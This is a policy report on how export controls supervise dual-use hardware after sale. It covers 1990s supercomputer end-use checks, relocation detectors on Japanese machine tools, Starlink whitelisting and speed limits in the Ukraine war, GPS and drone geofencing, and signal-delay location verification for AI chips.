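In mid-1995 they put $L$ at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research applications began at about 7,000 and a group of battlefield applications at about 10,000, so a threshold of 7,000 could still block both. But they expected $L$ to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put both groups beyond control. $U$ does not rise with $L$, because better software lets people solve the same problem on a slower machine.

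*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the reform President Clinton announced in October 1995. The resulting rule, set out in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies, in tier 1, could buy computers of any speed without an individual licence. Tier 2 countries, including South Korea and Poland, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. India, China, Pakistan and Russia were in tier 3, with the limits in the table. Iran, North Korea and five others were in tier 4, and the United States refused them nearly everything.

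The rule also left safeguards to the government's discretion. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that officials had voted against a supercomputer sale to Israel because Americans could not enter the site. After the reform, a machine below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, and the sale went ahead with the site still closed.

### The Russian laboratories and the 1998 rule

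Exporters could now ship computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries without a licence if they themselves judged the customer to be civilian. The GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 several high-performance computers were shipped without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over a sale to one of the laboratories, Arzamas-16, and paid an $8.5 million fine.

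Congress suspected that exporters did not know enough about their customers. From 1998 it required them to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice of such sales, and if any reviewing agency objected, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to tier 3 countries on or after 18 November 1997, even if the export had not needed a licence. The table shows the visits for the first year's exports.

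| Country | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 (27%) |

China refused inspection visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998. It then allowed them only for computers with a Chinese end-user certificate, which American exporters did not yet have to obtain. As in Iraq before 1991, the buyer's government largely decided what inspectors saw.

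Typically, two agents spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. They recorded each computer's serial number, asked who had remote access and looked for signs of a military owner, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial office. The Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable. Another check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

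GAO concluded that the visits confirmed where a computer was but were limited in what they could show about its use. A visiting agent could not tell what a computer had calculated the previous month unless someone had kept accurate logs and the agent could interpret them. Across tier 3, a buyer who moved a computer had about a 27% chance of a visit, but misuse of a computer left in place was much less likely to be detected.

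The advance notices probably stopped more. Agencies objected to 101 of the 938 proposed sales they reviewed up to March 1999. The Commerce Department then approved 16 licences, refused six and returned 79 applications without a decision. Returning an application blocked the sale unless the exporter applied again. Some of the 79 were for orders the customer had cancelled or changed, so not all of them were dangerous sales. Nine of the objections concerned customers who had already bought such computers without a licence.

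The Commerce Department complained that the visits took agents away from investigations, and predicted that the visits would soon become impossible as computers got cheaper and faster. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when that would happen.

### Why supervision faded

In the early 1990s, just over 300 of Cray's main supercomputers were in use worldwide. They were easy to track because they came from a single maker and were hard to install. Meanwhile, a dozen or more firms were selling about 500,000 workstations a year, and owners resold them after a few years. No government could put guards and a log reader beside each one. By the end of the decade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies planned to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which the law required a visit.

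Groups of ordinary computers also began to do a supercomputer's work. IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had replaced a Cray X-MP, the type of computer India had bought. A buyer could assemble such a cluster from machines that were each below the threshold. GAO suggested studying whether makers could block upgrades by physically modifying computers sold to tier 3 countries, but according to GAO, the agencies never examined the idea.

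Foreign competition seems to have mattered less than American firms' own mass-market products, which were enough to undermine the controls. GAO found in 1998 that American manufacturers reported losing no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals, and that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers. The end of the Cold War and pressure from American firms made the government more willing to loosen the controls.

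The United States stopped using MTOPS in 2006 because the formula gave cheap off-the-shelf systems the same rating as specialised high-end ones, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). In August 2026, the regulations still required a security plan with an application to export a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country, according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*.

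### Whether AI chips will go the same way

AI chips are already too numerous to supervise the way supercomputers were in the 1980s. Goodman, Levin and colleagues proposed loosening controls on most technologies once makers had sold 100,000 units, and makers sell millions of AI chips a year. However, training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place, so inspectors could count data centres instead of chips. Small batches are harder to track, as the smuggling of AI servers shows.

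Price is less of a problem with AI chips so far. A server with eight leading chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and few firms can make the chips, whereas the workstations of the 1990s cost tens of thousands of dollars or less and came from many factories.

Clusters of ordinary computers are a weaker substitute for AI chips than they were for a Cray, because training a large model requires processors to exchange data constantly, and consumer hardware has slower links and less memory. A patient buyer can still make up some of the difference by using more of the weaker chips and spending more on electricity and engineering. China's own AI chips are a closer parallel to the Param. But Indian engineers could buy the Param's processors on the open market, while Chinese chip designers need advanced factories, and the United States and its allies also restrict the equipment for those factories.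 The gap between $L$ and the best chips could therefore last longer than it did in the 1990s. $U$ is still likely to fall as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

Reviewing programs would be harder now. The New Delhi centre had one main task, while a data centre that rents out AI chips may have hundreds of customers, many of whom keep their code secret. American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when Israeli universities wanted a Cray that many researchers would share. One official who opposed the sale said "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The Energy Department disagreed and supported the sale of the Cray but not of some smaller computers, because it thought scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to be noticed on a small machine of their own.

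## Machine tools that stop working when moved

Machine tools, the factory machines that cut metal into parts, are too numerous to supervise one by one, as fast computers were by the late 1990s. Some makers therefore fit a relocation detector, which locks the machine when somebody moves it and keeps it locked until the maker approves the new site. Japan's trade ministry, METI, has included the device in its export rules since 2009.

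### Why governments control machine tools

In a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a built-in computer called the controller guides the cutter along a programmed path. A basic milling machine moves the cutter in three directions. A five-axis machine can also tilt and turn the cutter or the workpiece, so it can shape a curved part, such as a turbine blade, without anyone reclamping the part at a new angle, which would introduce small errors.

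Missile makers need the same ability, and precise machine tools can also make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. METI's *Recent Trends in Security Trade Control* (2025) gives exporters the example of one machine that can serve both centrifuges and car manufacture. According to the English text published by Japanese Law Translation, Japan's list of nuclear-related goods includes machine tools that can follow a contour along two or more axes and meet further technical conditions.

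Without a lock, an exporter depends largely on the buyer's promise. In 1999 American prosecutors indicted CATIC, a Chinese aviation trading company, for diverting American machine tools to a plant that made cruise missiles and military aircraft. According to the *Testimony of Gary Milhollin*, they accused CATIC of getting the machines out of the United States in 1995 by falsely promising to use them only for civilian purposes. The machines' military value was already known, because they had made parts for an American bomber and a nuclear missile.

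### How the lock works

METI's October 2010 notice on prior consent defines a relocation detector as a device that keeps a moved machine from running until someone enters a password or completes a similar check. The maker must guarantee that the detector reliably registers any move off the original floor, even within the same building. A notice in *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, 2024) warns owners that the machine will also stop if it vibrates beyond a set limit. A vibration sensor needs no satellite signal or internet connection, so it can work inside a closed factory.

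The owner asks the maker for the password to restart the machine. Under METI's notice, the maker must get the exporter's consent before releasing the password, and the exporter must first check whether the owner has broken its written assurances.

DMG MORI, a German-Japanese maker, also sends an employee to the site. According to its *Export Control*, the company fits GPS-based detectors to all its machines. Its export-control staff register the coordinates of the planned site and the name of the employee who will go there. Before the machine will run, the employee must take a new reading on site and confirm that it matches the registered coordinates. During the visit, the maker can also see who is using the machine, though only on that day.

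### What METI offered in return

METI first encouraged relocation detectors by praising, in 2007, some makers that had introduced them. The buyer of a controlled machine normally promises to get the exporter's consent before moving it. In November 2009 METI let buyers of some machines with detectors leave out that promise for moves within the same country that did not change the owner or user. It extended this concession to more types of machine the following year. The exporter still needed a licence, and still had to agree before the maker released the password, so the concession mostly saved paperwork.

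METI went further in March 2014 and made the detector a condition of stock sales to many countries. In a stock sale, a maker ships machines to a foreign dealer before anyone knows who the final customer will be. The new rule opened stock sales to China and India, according to CISTEC's *Request to Review Tighter Rules on Stock Sales to Southeast Asia* (2015). CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, called that part reasonable. But METI had previously allowed stock sales without detectors to Taiwan and six Southeast Asian countries, so the new condition was an extra restriction there. CISTEC asked METI to drop it for those seven destinations.

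METI imposed the condition because buyers kept breaking their assurances. Seven years later, machine tools still accounted for almost all these breaches, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC's *Request Concerning Incentives for Relocation Detectors* (2021). The two organisations asked METI not to count an unauthorised move, resale or re-export as a breach if the detector had locked the machine. They argued that a locked machine cannot cut anything, so it poses no security risk. That is true only while the lock holds. As proof, the exporter would submit photographs of the machine, its locked screen and its serial number, but these would not show where the machine was or whether someone might later defeat the lock.

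### Machines in weapons plants

Ukraine's military intelligence has identified nearly 1,400 Western machine tools at more than 160 Russian weapons plants. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, estimates in *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) that over 80% of them arrived before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when Western governments had not yet banned such exports outright. Makers often assumed that the machines would produce car parts or household appliances. A relocation detector does not stop an owner from making weapons with a machine that stays where the maker or dealer installed it.

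The same may be true of some machines at China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei studied more than 900 of the laboratory's bidding and contract documents and found that it had bought many Western machine tools, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program*. The sales appeared to be legal for the Western companies. Japan responded by adding the laboratory to its list of organisations of concern, as the Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list* reports. Exporters now need permission to supply the laboratory unless the goods clearly will not help to develop weapons of mass destruction, a check on the user that a motion sensor cannot perform.

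Tsugami, a Japanese lathe maker, is a clearer case of diversion after sale. According to Prots (2025), in *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*, METI found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and investigators have traced about 30 to Russia. The missing machines may be a small part of the trade. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) puts Russia's imports of Tsugami machines at 2 to 3 million dollars a year in 2020 and 2021, and at over 62 million dollars in 2024, including parts. One Chinese trader, Ele Technology, which registered as a company seven weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, shipped 49 million dollars' worth in less than ten months of 2024.

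Prots reports that Tsugami's machines in Russia "cannot be remotely disabled", but a relocation detector can stop a machine without a remote command. StateWatch found Tsugami lathes in use at Russian weapons plants, so either those lathes had no detector, someone got around it, or the lathes were already there before the war.

### Missing locks or weak ones

Some diverted machines are too old to have had a detector. C4ADS, a Washington research group, found Russian arms makers buying second-hand machine tools from China. Its analyst Allen Maggard told the Financial Times, as quoted by Business Insider, that a machine two or three decades old can still produce simple weapon components. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows that Ele Technology was selling a Tsugami machine from 2001, eight years before METI's first notice on detectors.

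Age cannot explain most of the Tsugami trade, however, because almost all the machines that Russia imported in 2023 and 2024 were unused. Many of them probably never came under the Japanese rules on detectors. When StateWatch's researchers posed as buyers for a Russian radar manufacturer, a Chinese distributor eventually said it could not supply Japanese-built lathes, but offered any model from Tsugami's factory in China. METI's condition applies to controlled machines exported from Japan. Even for exports from Japan, METI (2025) tells companies they need not report resales of stock goods covered only by its catch-all controls, which apply to items too ordinary for the main list.

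Evidence also suggests that some locks fail. In 2024 an employee of Dalkos, a Russian machinery supplier, told a journalist posing as a customer that the firm obtained machines through fictitious sales to neighbouring countries. The employee said Dalkos would decline an order if the manufacturer could see the machine's location, because Dalkos could not then activate the machine in Russia. But the employee also said that richer clients had found technicians who could disable the trackers, and another company offered to disable them for about $5,600 to $11,200.

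The refusal is the more believable part of this account, since a salesman has little reason to invent a limit on what he can sell. The claims about disabling trackers came from people advertising a service or describing other people's success. If the price they gave is accurate, it is small compared with the cost of a five-axis machine, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In that case, the device would stop opportunists but not an arms factory with money and patience.

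More of the known leaks therefore seem to have involved machines with no detector than machines whose detector was defeated. But the evidence is limited, because public accounts rarely record whether a particular machine had one. As recently as August 2024, DMG MORI (2024) said it was still "expanding the installation" of the devices, so its own coverage was incomplete.

### Withdrawing service after February 2022

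DMG MORI announced on 14 March 2022 that it was no longer active in Russia. Japan's ban on exporting listed machine tools there took effect four days later, according to METI's March 2023 summary of its export-control amendments. Machines already in Russia still needed repairs and spare parts, so their makers could pressure the owners by refusing to provide them. Kalashnikov, the Russian arms manufacturer, reported difficulties in 2022 with the supply, maintenance and servicing of its equipment.

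Other firms filled part of the gap. Leaked documents described in Yurchenko's *Investigation* (2026) show that Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss machinery dealer, had contracts with 87 Russian companies between 2024 and late 2025. Fifty-one of them were in the defence sector, and Kalashnikov was the largest customer. The contracts were worth nearly 3 million dollars, or only about 34,000 dollars per company. Galika-Service's staff looked for spare parts around the world. Customs data cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) show that at least 1.2 million dollars' worth of equipment from DMG MORI's Polish factory reached Russia between the invasion and November 2024.

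Withdrawing software also had limits. A Russian reseller of Siemens software for managing design and production told the undercover journalist that it still had permanent licences to sell. The software runs without a connection to Siemens, so Siemens could withhold updates but not switch it off.

In 2023 an internal DMG MORI investigation found that employees in Moscow had sold 122 Russian-built machines without management's approval. The company identified the buyers as three civilian firms. *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024), by the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo, cites documents that cast doubt on DMG MORI's claim that it stopped sales at the start of the war.

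The Russian government took over DMG MORI's factory in Ulyanovsk in February 2024 and restarted it for the defence industry. According to Russian media, the plant exhibited copies of two DMG MORI models in autumn 2025. Kalashnikov had also been expanding its own machine-tool production, from a target of 100 machines in 2022 to an expected 320 or so in 2024. These figures, which come from Russian media and Rostec, the state company that owns Kalashnikov, don't measure the machines' precision. As with India's Param supercomputer, the loss of a foreign supplier encouraged domestic production, though wartime demand probably did too.

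China supplied 80–90% of Russia's imported machine tools in 2023 and 2024, according to a Ukrainian report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Third best option*. But of the 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants that Ukrainian intelligence listed in October 2026, 17 were from outside China (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries*). Some of the Chinese machines contain controllers from Siemens or the Japanese company Fanuc. StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* (2026) calls the controller makers the only remaining point of leverage. A controller maker could build in a lock, but it would have to rely on the Chinese machine builder to identify the final customer.

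### Depending on the maker

A relocation lock is most effective against an owner who expects to need the maker again. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024) warns that an owner who breaks an assurance may lose service on its other machines, including those it has used properly. For a factory with thirty Japanese machines, that penalty could far outweigh the gain from secretly selling one. A Russian arms plant that has already lost the maker's service has much less to fear. The maker's incentives are mixed, because it may hope to sell again to the customer it has to refuse.

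This dependence burdens honest owners whenever they rearrange a factory. Because only certain people may enter the password, companies without a local service network have to send someone from Japan. Makers told CISTEC that adding a detector to a small lathe would make it unable to compete on price. They also complained that the condition burdened conscientious dealers because others had broken their promises.

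An owner can depend on the manufacturer for decades. The owner's assurances remain in force until it sells or scraps the machine, which may last longer than the company that built it. The builders' association tells owners who cannot reach their supplier to contact the manufacturer instead. If the manufacturer has closed and nobody has taken over its passwords, an owner who moves a working machine to the next building may never be able to restart it. A ministry or trade association could keep copies of the passwords, but those copies could also be stolen.

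## Starlink terminals and drones limited by place and speed

A relocation lock has to work on its own because the maker of a machine tool usually has no live connection to the machine. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, gives the seller much more control. A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, so the company can refuse it service at any moment. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used Starlink. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government have tried to cut off only the Russians, but in October 2026 a speed limit affected Ukraine's own drones.

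### How the network recognises a terminal

A Starlink terminal is a flat dish that exchanges data with satellites passing overhead. It uses a unique identity and cryptographic keys to identify itself before the network will carry its traffic, much as a chip signs an attestation. SpaceX also ties each terminal to a customer account. To register a terminal in Ukraine, the owner supplies the kit number from the box, the terminal's identifier (UTID) and the account number, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Countering russian drones*.

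The network also needs the terminal's approximate location, because each satellite aims its beams at small patches of ground called cells. SpaceX can deny service to a whole cell or to a single terminal inside it. A terminal that reported a position far from its real one would probably lose its signal, since the satellite would aim at the wrong place.

A series of positions gives the terminal's speed. Speed is a rough proxy for use, since a dish moving at 200 km/h is not fixed to a building. But speed cannot show whether a fast drone is attacking a fuel depot or chasing another drone.

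### Service limits and smuggled terminals

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and by 2025 the country had about 50,000 terminals. SpaceX limited the service by area from early on. In September 2022 its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack. A few weeks later, Ukrainian soldiers advancing into recaptured territory reported losing their connections, possibly because SpaceX's coverage map had not kept up with changes in the front line. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

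SpaceX said it did not sell to Russia, but Russian forces bought Starlink terminals through other countries. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian forces were using them for fixed positions on the battlefield by the end of 2023, and widely by 2025. TechSpot reports that smugglers brought in thousands through the black market in Central Asia.

Area limits could not solve this problem because the two armies were often only a few kilometres apart, so switching off a contested cell would have cut off Ukrainian troops as well. SpaceX could see where each terminal was but not which army was holding it. Account details did not help much, because a smuggled terminal could have a paid-up account in the name of somebody in a third country.

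In December 2025 Russian forces began putting Starlink terminals on drones in large numbers. Operators could then steer the drones by live video over long distances, and the drones were hard to jam. On 26 January 2026 one circled over Kyiv for several hours, according to Khimich. Ukraine decided to identify every legitimate terminal in the country and have SpaceX block the rest.

### Registration in February 2026

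Ukraine and SpaceX agreed on the change within days. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said on 29 January that his ministry was working with SpaceX, and Musk offered help the next day, according to Ukrainian News. On 1 February Musk said the company's first steps had worked. Since 2 February, a terminal anywhere in Ukraine may operate only if its identifiers are on an approved list, or "whitelist". The Ukrainian government compiles the list and SpaceX enforces it.

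Accounts differ on when the Russians lost service. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, dates the block to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish government-funded research centre, says SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February. They probably differ because SpaceX imposed a speed limit first and applied the list of registered terminals a few days later.

Military communications officers register terminals through DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield information system, and businesses use a government website. Civilians must apply in person with an identity document and taxpayer number, because the government refused to let them register online, citing security. Anyone with several terminals has to bring them all. The ministry also announced that approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. Ukrainian drones were later using ordinary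 Starlink at up to 160 km/h, so this limit cannot have applied to everyone for long.

The list blocked honest users until officials had processed their applications. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*, approval took up to 48 hours, and the first batch contained only terminals submitted by the end of 3 February. People were queuing from early morning at service centres that Russian attacks had left without mains power. Users could not check whether a terminal was on the list, and the ministry would not yet explain how to appeal against a block. Soldiers' privately bought terminals needed registration too. The ministry called the process "large-scale" but did not say how many terminals had been registered.

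### What changed at the front

A source in Ukraine's General Staff, who had an obvious interest in reporting success, said that the block had damaged Russian communications and led to fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a deputy battalion commander near Lyman gave more specific evidence, saying that Russian drone pilots had gone back to passing information by radio and that he could intercept their messages.

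Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian cyber unit set up a fake registration service on the messaging app Telegram to trick Russian soldiers who wanted their Starlink service back. The unit said that soldiers gave it sensitive battlefield data and in many cases paid to register.

After the cut-off, Ukraine carried out its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023 and retook more than 200 square kilometres, according to The Insider's *No connection*. It is hard to say how much of that was due to Starlink, since an offensive's success also depends on troops, weather and ammunition. Russian forces were still gaining ground in and around Kostiantynivka and had partly regained the initiative in Kupiansk, according to the same OSW report that describes the cut-off.

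### Russian agents on the approved list

Russia responded by paying people in Ukraine to register terminals for it. *Dnipro Suspect Arrested Over 1,000 Smuggled Starlink Terminals* (Dubovyk, 2026) reports that Ukraine's security service detained a man in Dnipro in July 2026 and accused him of activating more than 1,000 terminals. Investigators say that a recruiter found him through Telegram and that he registered the terminals at post offices using other people's details. The authorities blocked all the terminals.

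Other cases were smaller. One agent registered 27 terminals in the frontline town of Izium, and one later turned up with Russian troops in occupied Zaporizhzhia region, according to Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»*. In November two Ukrainians were accused of registering more than 160 terminals in the names of other citizens, including children, according to Regionews.UA's *Понад 160 Starlink для армії РФ*. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detained three more russian agents who registered Starlink terminals for ruscists* describes a deserter who opened an account in his own name and passed the details to his Russian handler.

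The three cases with figures involve roughly 1,200 terminals in total, but they cover only the agents Ukraine caught. They also show that the cut-off made access harder. Before February a Russian unit needed only a smuggled dish and a subscription. Now it also needs somebody in Ukraine who will risk a prison sentence, and that person's whole batch can lose service at once if investigators find the pattern. In July the government tightened registration by requiring both the kit number and the UTID, according to UNN's *В Украине обновили верификацию Starlink*.

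Khimich draws the harsher conclusion that a network freely open to civilians cannot reliably keep out military users, and that a government must therefore either restrict civilian purchase and use or accept the abuse. Ukraine has in effect restricted civilian use by requiring every owner to show identification. The list did not loosen any export control on Russia, but it let Ukraine keep running a service that might otherwise have been too dangerous.

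### Scam compounds in Myanmar

SpaceX disabled Starlink terminals in Myanmar without a register. Criminal gangs there run online fraud from guarded compounds near the Thai border, often with trafficked workers. In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet supplies to several border towns. Many compounds put Starlink dishes on their roofs, although SpaceX had no licence to operate in Myanmar. In October 2025 Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 kits near suspected scam centres.

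Location was a better guide to unauthorised use at the compounds in Myanmar than on the Ukrainian front, because the dishes stayed still and stood in clusters on buildings that journalists had already photographed from the air. But cutting off dishes near a compound may also disconnect a neighbouring clinic or family, and people in Myanmar rely on Starlink because the military government often blocks other connections.

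SpaceX could have acted much earlier. A Thai member of parliament publicly appealed to Musk in February 2025, eight months before the announcement. SpaceX was under less pressure in Myanmar, where the compounds were paying customers, than in Ukraine, where a government at war drew up a list and pressed for its use. The 2,500 disconnections also don't show how much fraud was prevented, because a gang can move to another town or find another connection.

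### Limits stored in the device

A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals and, unlike a Starlink terminal, sends nothing back. The United States, which runs GPS, can make the signal worse for everyone, as it did for civilian users until May 2000, but it can't cut off an individual user. Export rules therefore depend on limits built into the receiver.

An older US rule classed a satellite-navigation receiver as a military item if it could give a position above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h) or more. Engineers still call these the "CoCom limits", after the Western export-control committee of the Cold War. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, now uses a threshold for airborne receivers of 600 metres a second (2,160 km/h), which is faster than an airliner flies but slower than a ballistic missile. Makers program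 ordinary receivers to stop giving a position beyond the limit.

The height and speed limits built into satellite navigation receivers spared sellers a broad restriction. Firms sell billions of phones and car navigators without asking who will use them. But the limits are only software, and a capable engineer can build a receiver without them. They also don't stop cruise missiles and most attack drones from using the receivers, because these fly well below both thresholds. Some makers applied the old rule too strictly, and their receivers stopped working above either threshold instead of only above both. As a result, amateur weather balloons, which rise slowly to about 30 km, lost their position halfway up.

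DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, used geofencing, which enables or disables a device according to its location. Its drones checked their satellite position against stored maps of airports, prisons and other sensitive sites, and would not take off inside these zones or fly into them. Pilots could ask DJI to unlock some zones. In January 2025 the company removed most of these blocks in the United States, a year after a similar change in much of Europe. Its app now shows official airspace data and a warning that the pilot can dismiss.

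DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for obeying the law, and that the authorities can now identify drones by the radio signals US rules require them to broadcast. In effect, DJI replaced a prevention tool with a detection tool. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, criticised the decision because many pilots know little about airspace rules, and the old system had stopped them from making mistakes. The old system was much less effective against determined users. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both flown large numbers of DJI drones with altered software that removes the company's restrictions, even though DJI suspended sales to both countries in April 2022.

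An attacker who owns the device can take it apart and try as often as necessary, and a method that works on one unit will often work on every unit of that model. With Starlink, the final check runs on SpaceX's equipment, which the attacker doesn't have. A false registration can succeed, but SpaceX can cancel it later without recovering the dish. An AI chip is more like a drone than a Starlink terminal, because it can calculate without connecting to its maker.

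### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

A supplier that can refuse service to unauthorised users can also refuse it to legitimate customers. Ukrainian forces use Starshield, a separate SpaceX service for defence and government customers, on drones that fly too fast for ordinary Starlink. On 13 October 2026 Starshield stopped working above 100 miles an hour (about 160 km/h), according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said the armed forces had received no warning and that several missions had failed. A video from one commander shows two drones losing their connection as they climb, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026).

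Full service returned on 24 October, but it is still unclear who ordered the limit. According to KSL's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*, Musk said SpaceX had restricted ordinary Starlink because Ukraine had broken its terms by using a civilian service for deadly drone strikes. He said the US government controlled any change to Starshield. President Trump said he had not made the decision, and his secretaries of state and defence denied any government involvement. The vice-president, however, hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk.

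Beskrestnov linked the limit to politics. The previous week, the United States had reportedly threatened to stop sharing intelligence and block arms deliveries unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries. The timing is consistent with his view but does not prove it. Smuggled dishes do not explain a limit on Starshield well, because SpaceX offers that service only to governments and armed forces.

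SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026) records that the speed limit returned in November. President Zelensky first said it affected the entire front line as well as occupied territory, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Starshield Speed Limits Hit All Russian-Occupied Ukraine, but Not Kyiv-Controlled Areas* reports that the defence ministry later found it only over occupied land. On 27 November, two military sources said Ukraine was losing many drones and cancelling some missions, according to Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026). The drones affected included the FP-2, which can carry 200 kg of explosives and fly up to 700 km.

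These limits are technically impressive because they allowed fast drones on one side of a front line and stopped them on the other without anyone touching a device. They also give governments a strong reason not to buy equipment that someone abroad can control remotely. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, asked Musk whether he was "playing politics" with his products and told him that his European customers were watching. Chinese officials raised a similar fear when they questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and US chip legislation contains a ban on shut-off functions.

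### Guarantees and rival networks

A buyer can ask for a contract that specifies who may order a limit, on what grounds and with how much notice. Ukraine is in a weak position because Starshield's customer is the Pentagon, according to The Insider, and its contract does not necessarily protect the soldiers who use the service. Permission can also depend on Washington. Ukraine sought US approval, and more than a billion dollars, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

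A better contract would help most if the supplier cut off service for commercial reasons or on its owner's whim. It would help much less if the supplier's government ordered the cut-off, since that government could override the contract. Compensation would also come too late for an army that lost its communications during an attack.

The supplier and the buyer's government could also share control, as the approved list suggests. Ukraine decides which terminals belong on the list, so SpaceX does not have to judge who is a Ukrainian soldier. An agreement could also require Ukraine's consent before SpaceX limits a listed terminal. But SpaceX would still operate the satellites, so Ukraine would have no technical means of enforcing that requirement.

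A second network gives the buyer more protection. With German funding, Ukraine already uses some terminals from OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat. OneWeb has just over 600 satellites, while Starlink has thousands, and it still depends partly on SpaceX. Eutelsat planned to launch 32 replacement satellites on a SpaceX rocket on 30 November, according to SatNews. Amazon is building another large network, but it is also an American company, so its network would protect Ukraine from Musk but not from Washington. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², is not due to begin full service until around 2030.

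Russia is also building a satellite network, Rassvet, that no foreign company could switch off. According to Katola's *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (2026), Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms that work on it, 23 of which face no sanctions from Ukraine's allies. Rassvet is still far from replacing Starlink. In September 2026, The Insider reported that sixteen Rassvet satellites had failed to reach their working altitude on schedule.

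## Locating AI chips by signal delay

Unlike a Starlink terminal, an AI chip works without an outside network, so it will keep running if somebody takes it to another country. Ping-based location verification can check the chip's location remotely. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. This gives only a rough position, but that is often enough for officials, who may need to know, for example, whether a server sold to Malaysia is now in China.

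The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using the method for export controls in 2024. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued that better tracking of chips could reduce "the need for broad country-level export bans or license requirements". Congress is now considering a bill that would require some form of location verification.

### From a delay to a distance

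Suppose the owner of the AI server in Johor has to show a landmark server in Singapore that the AI server is still nearby. The landmark sends it a new random number and starts a clock. One of the server's AI chips signs the number with its secret key, as in any attestation, and returns it. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new, the owner cannot prepare a signed reply in advance to make it arrive sooner.

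Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If $t$ is the time for the round trip and $v$ is the speed of the signal, the distance $d$ between the chip and the landmark must satisfy

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km, so a reply in 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

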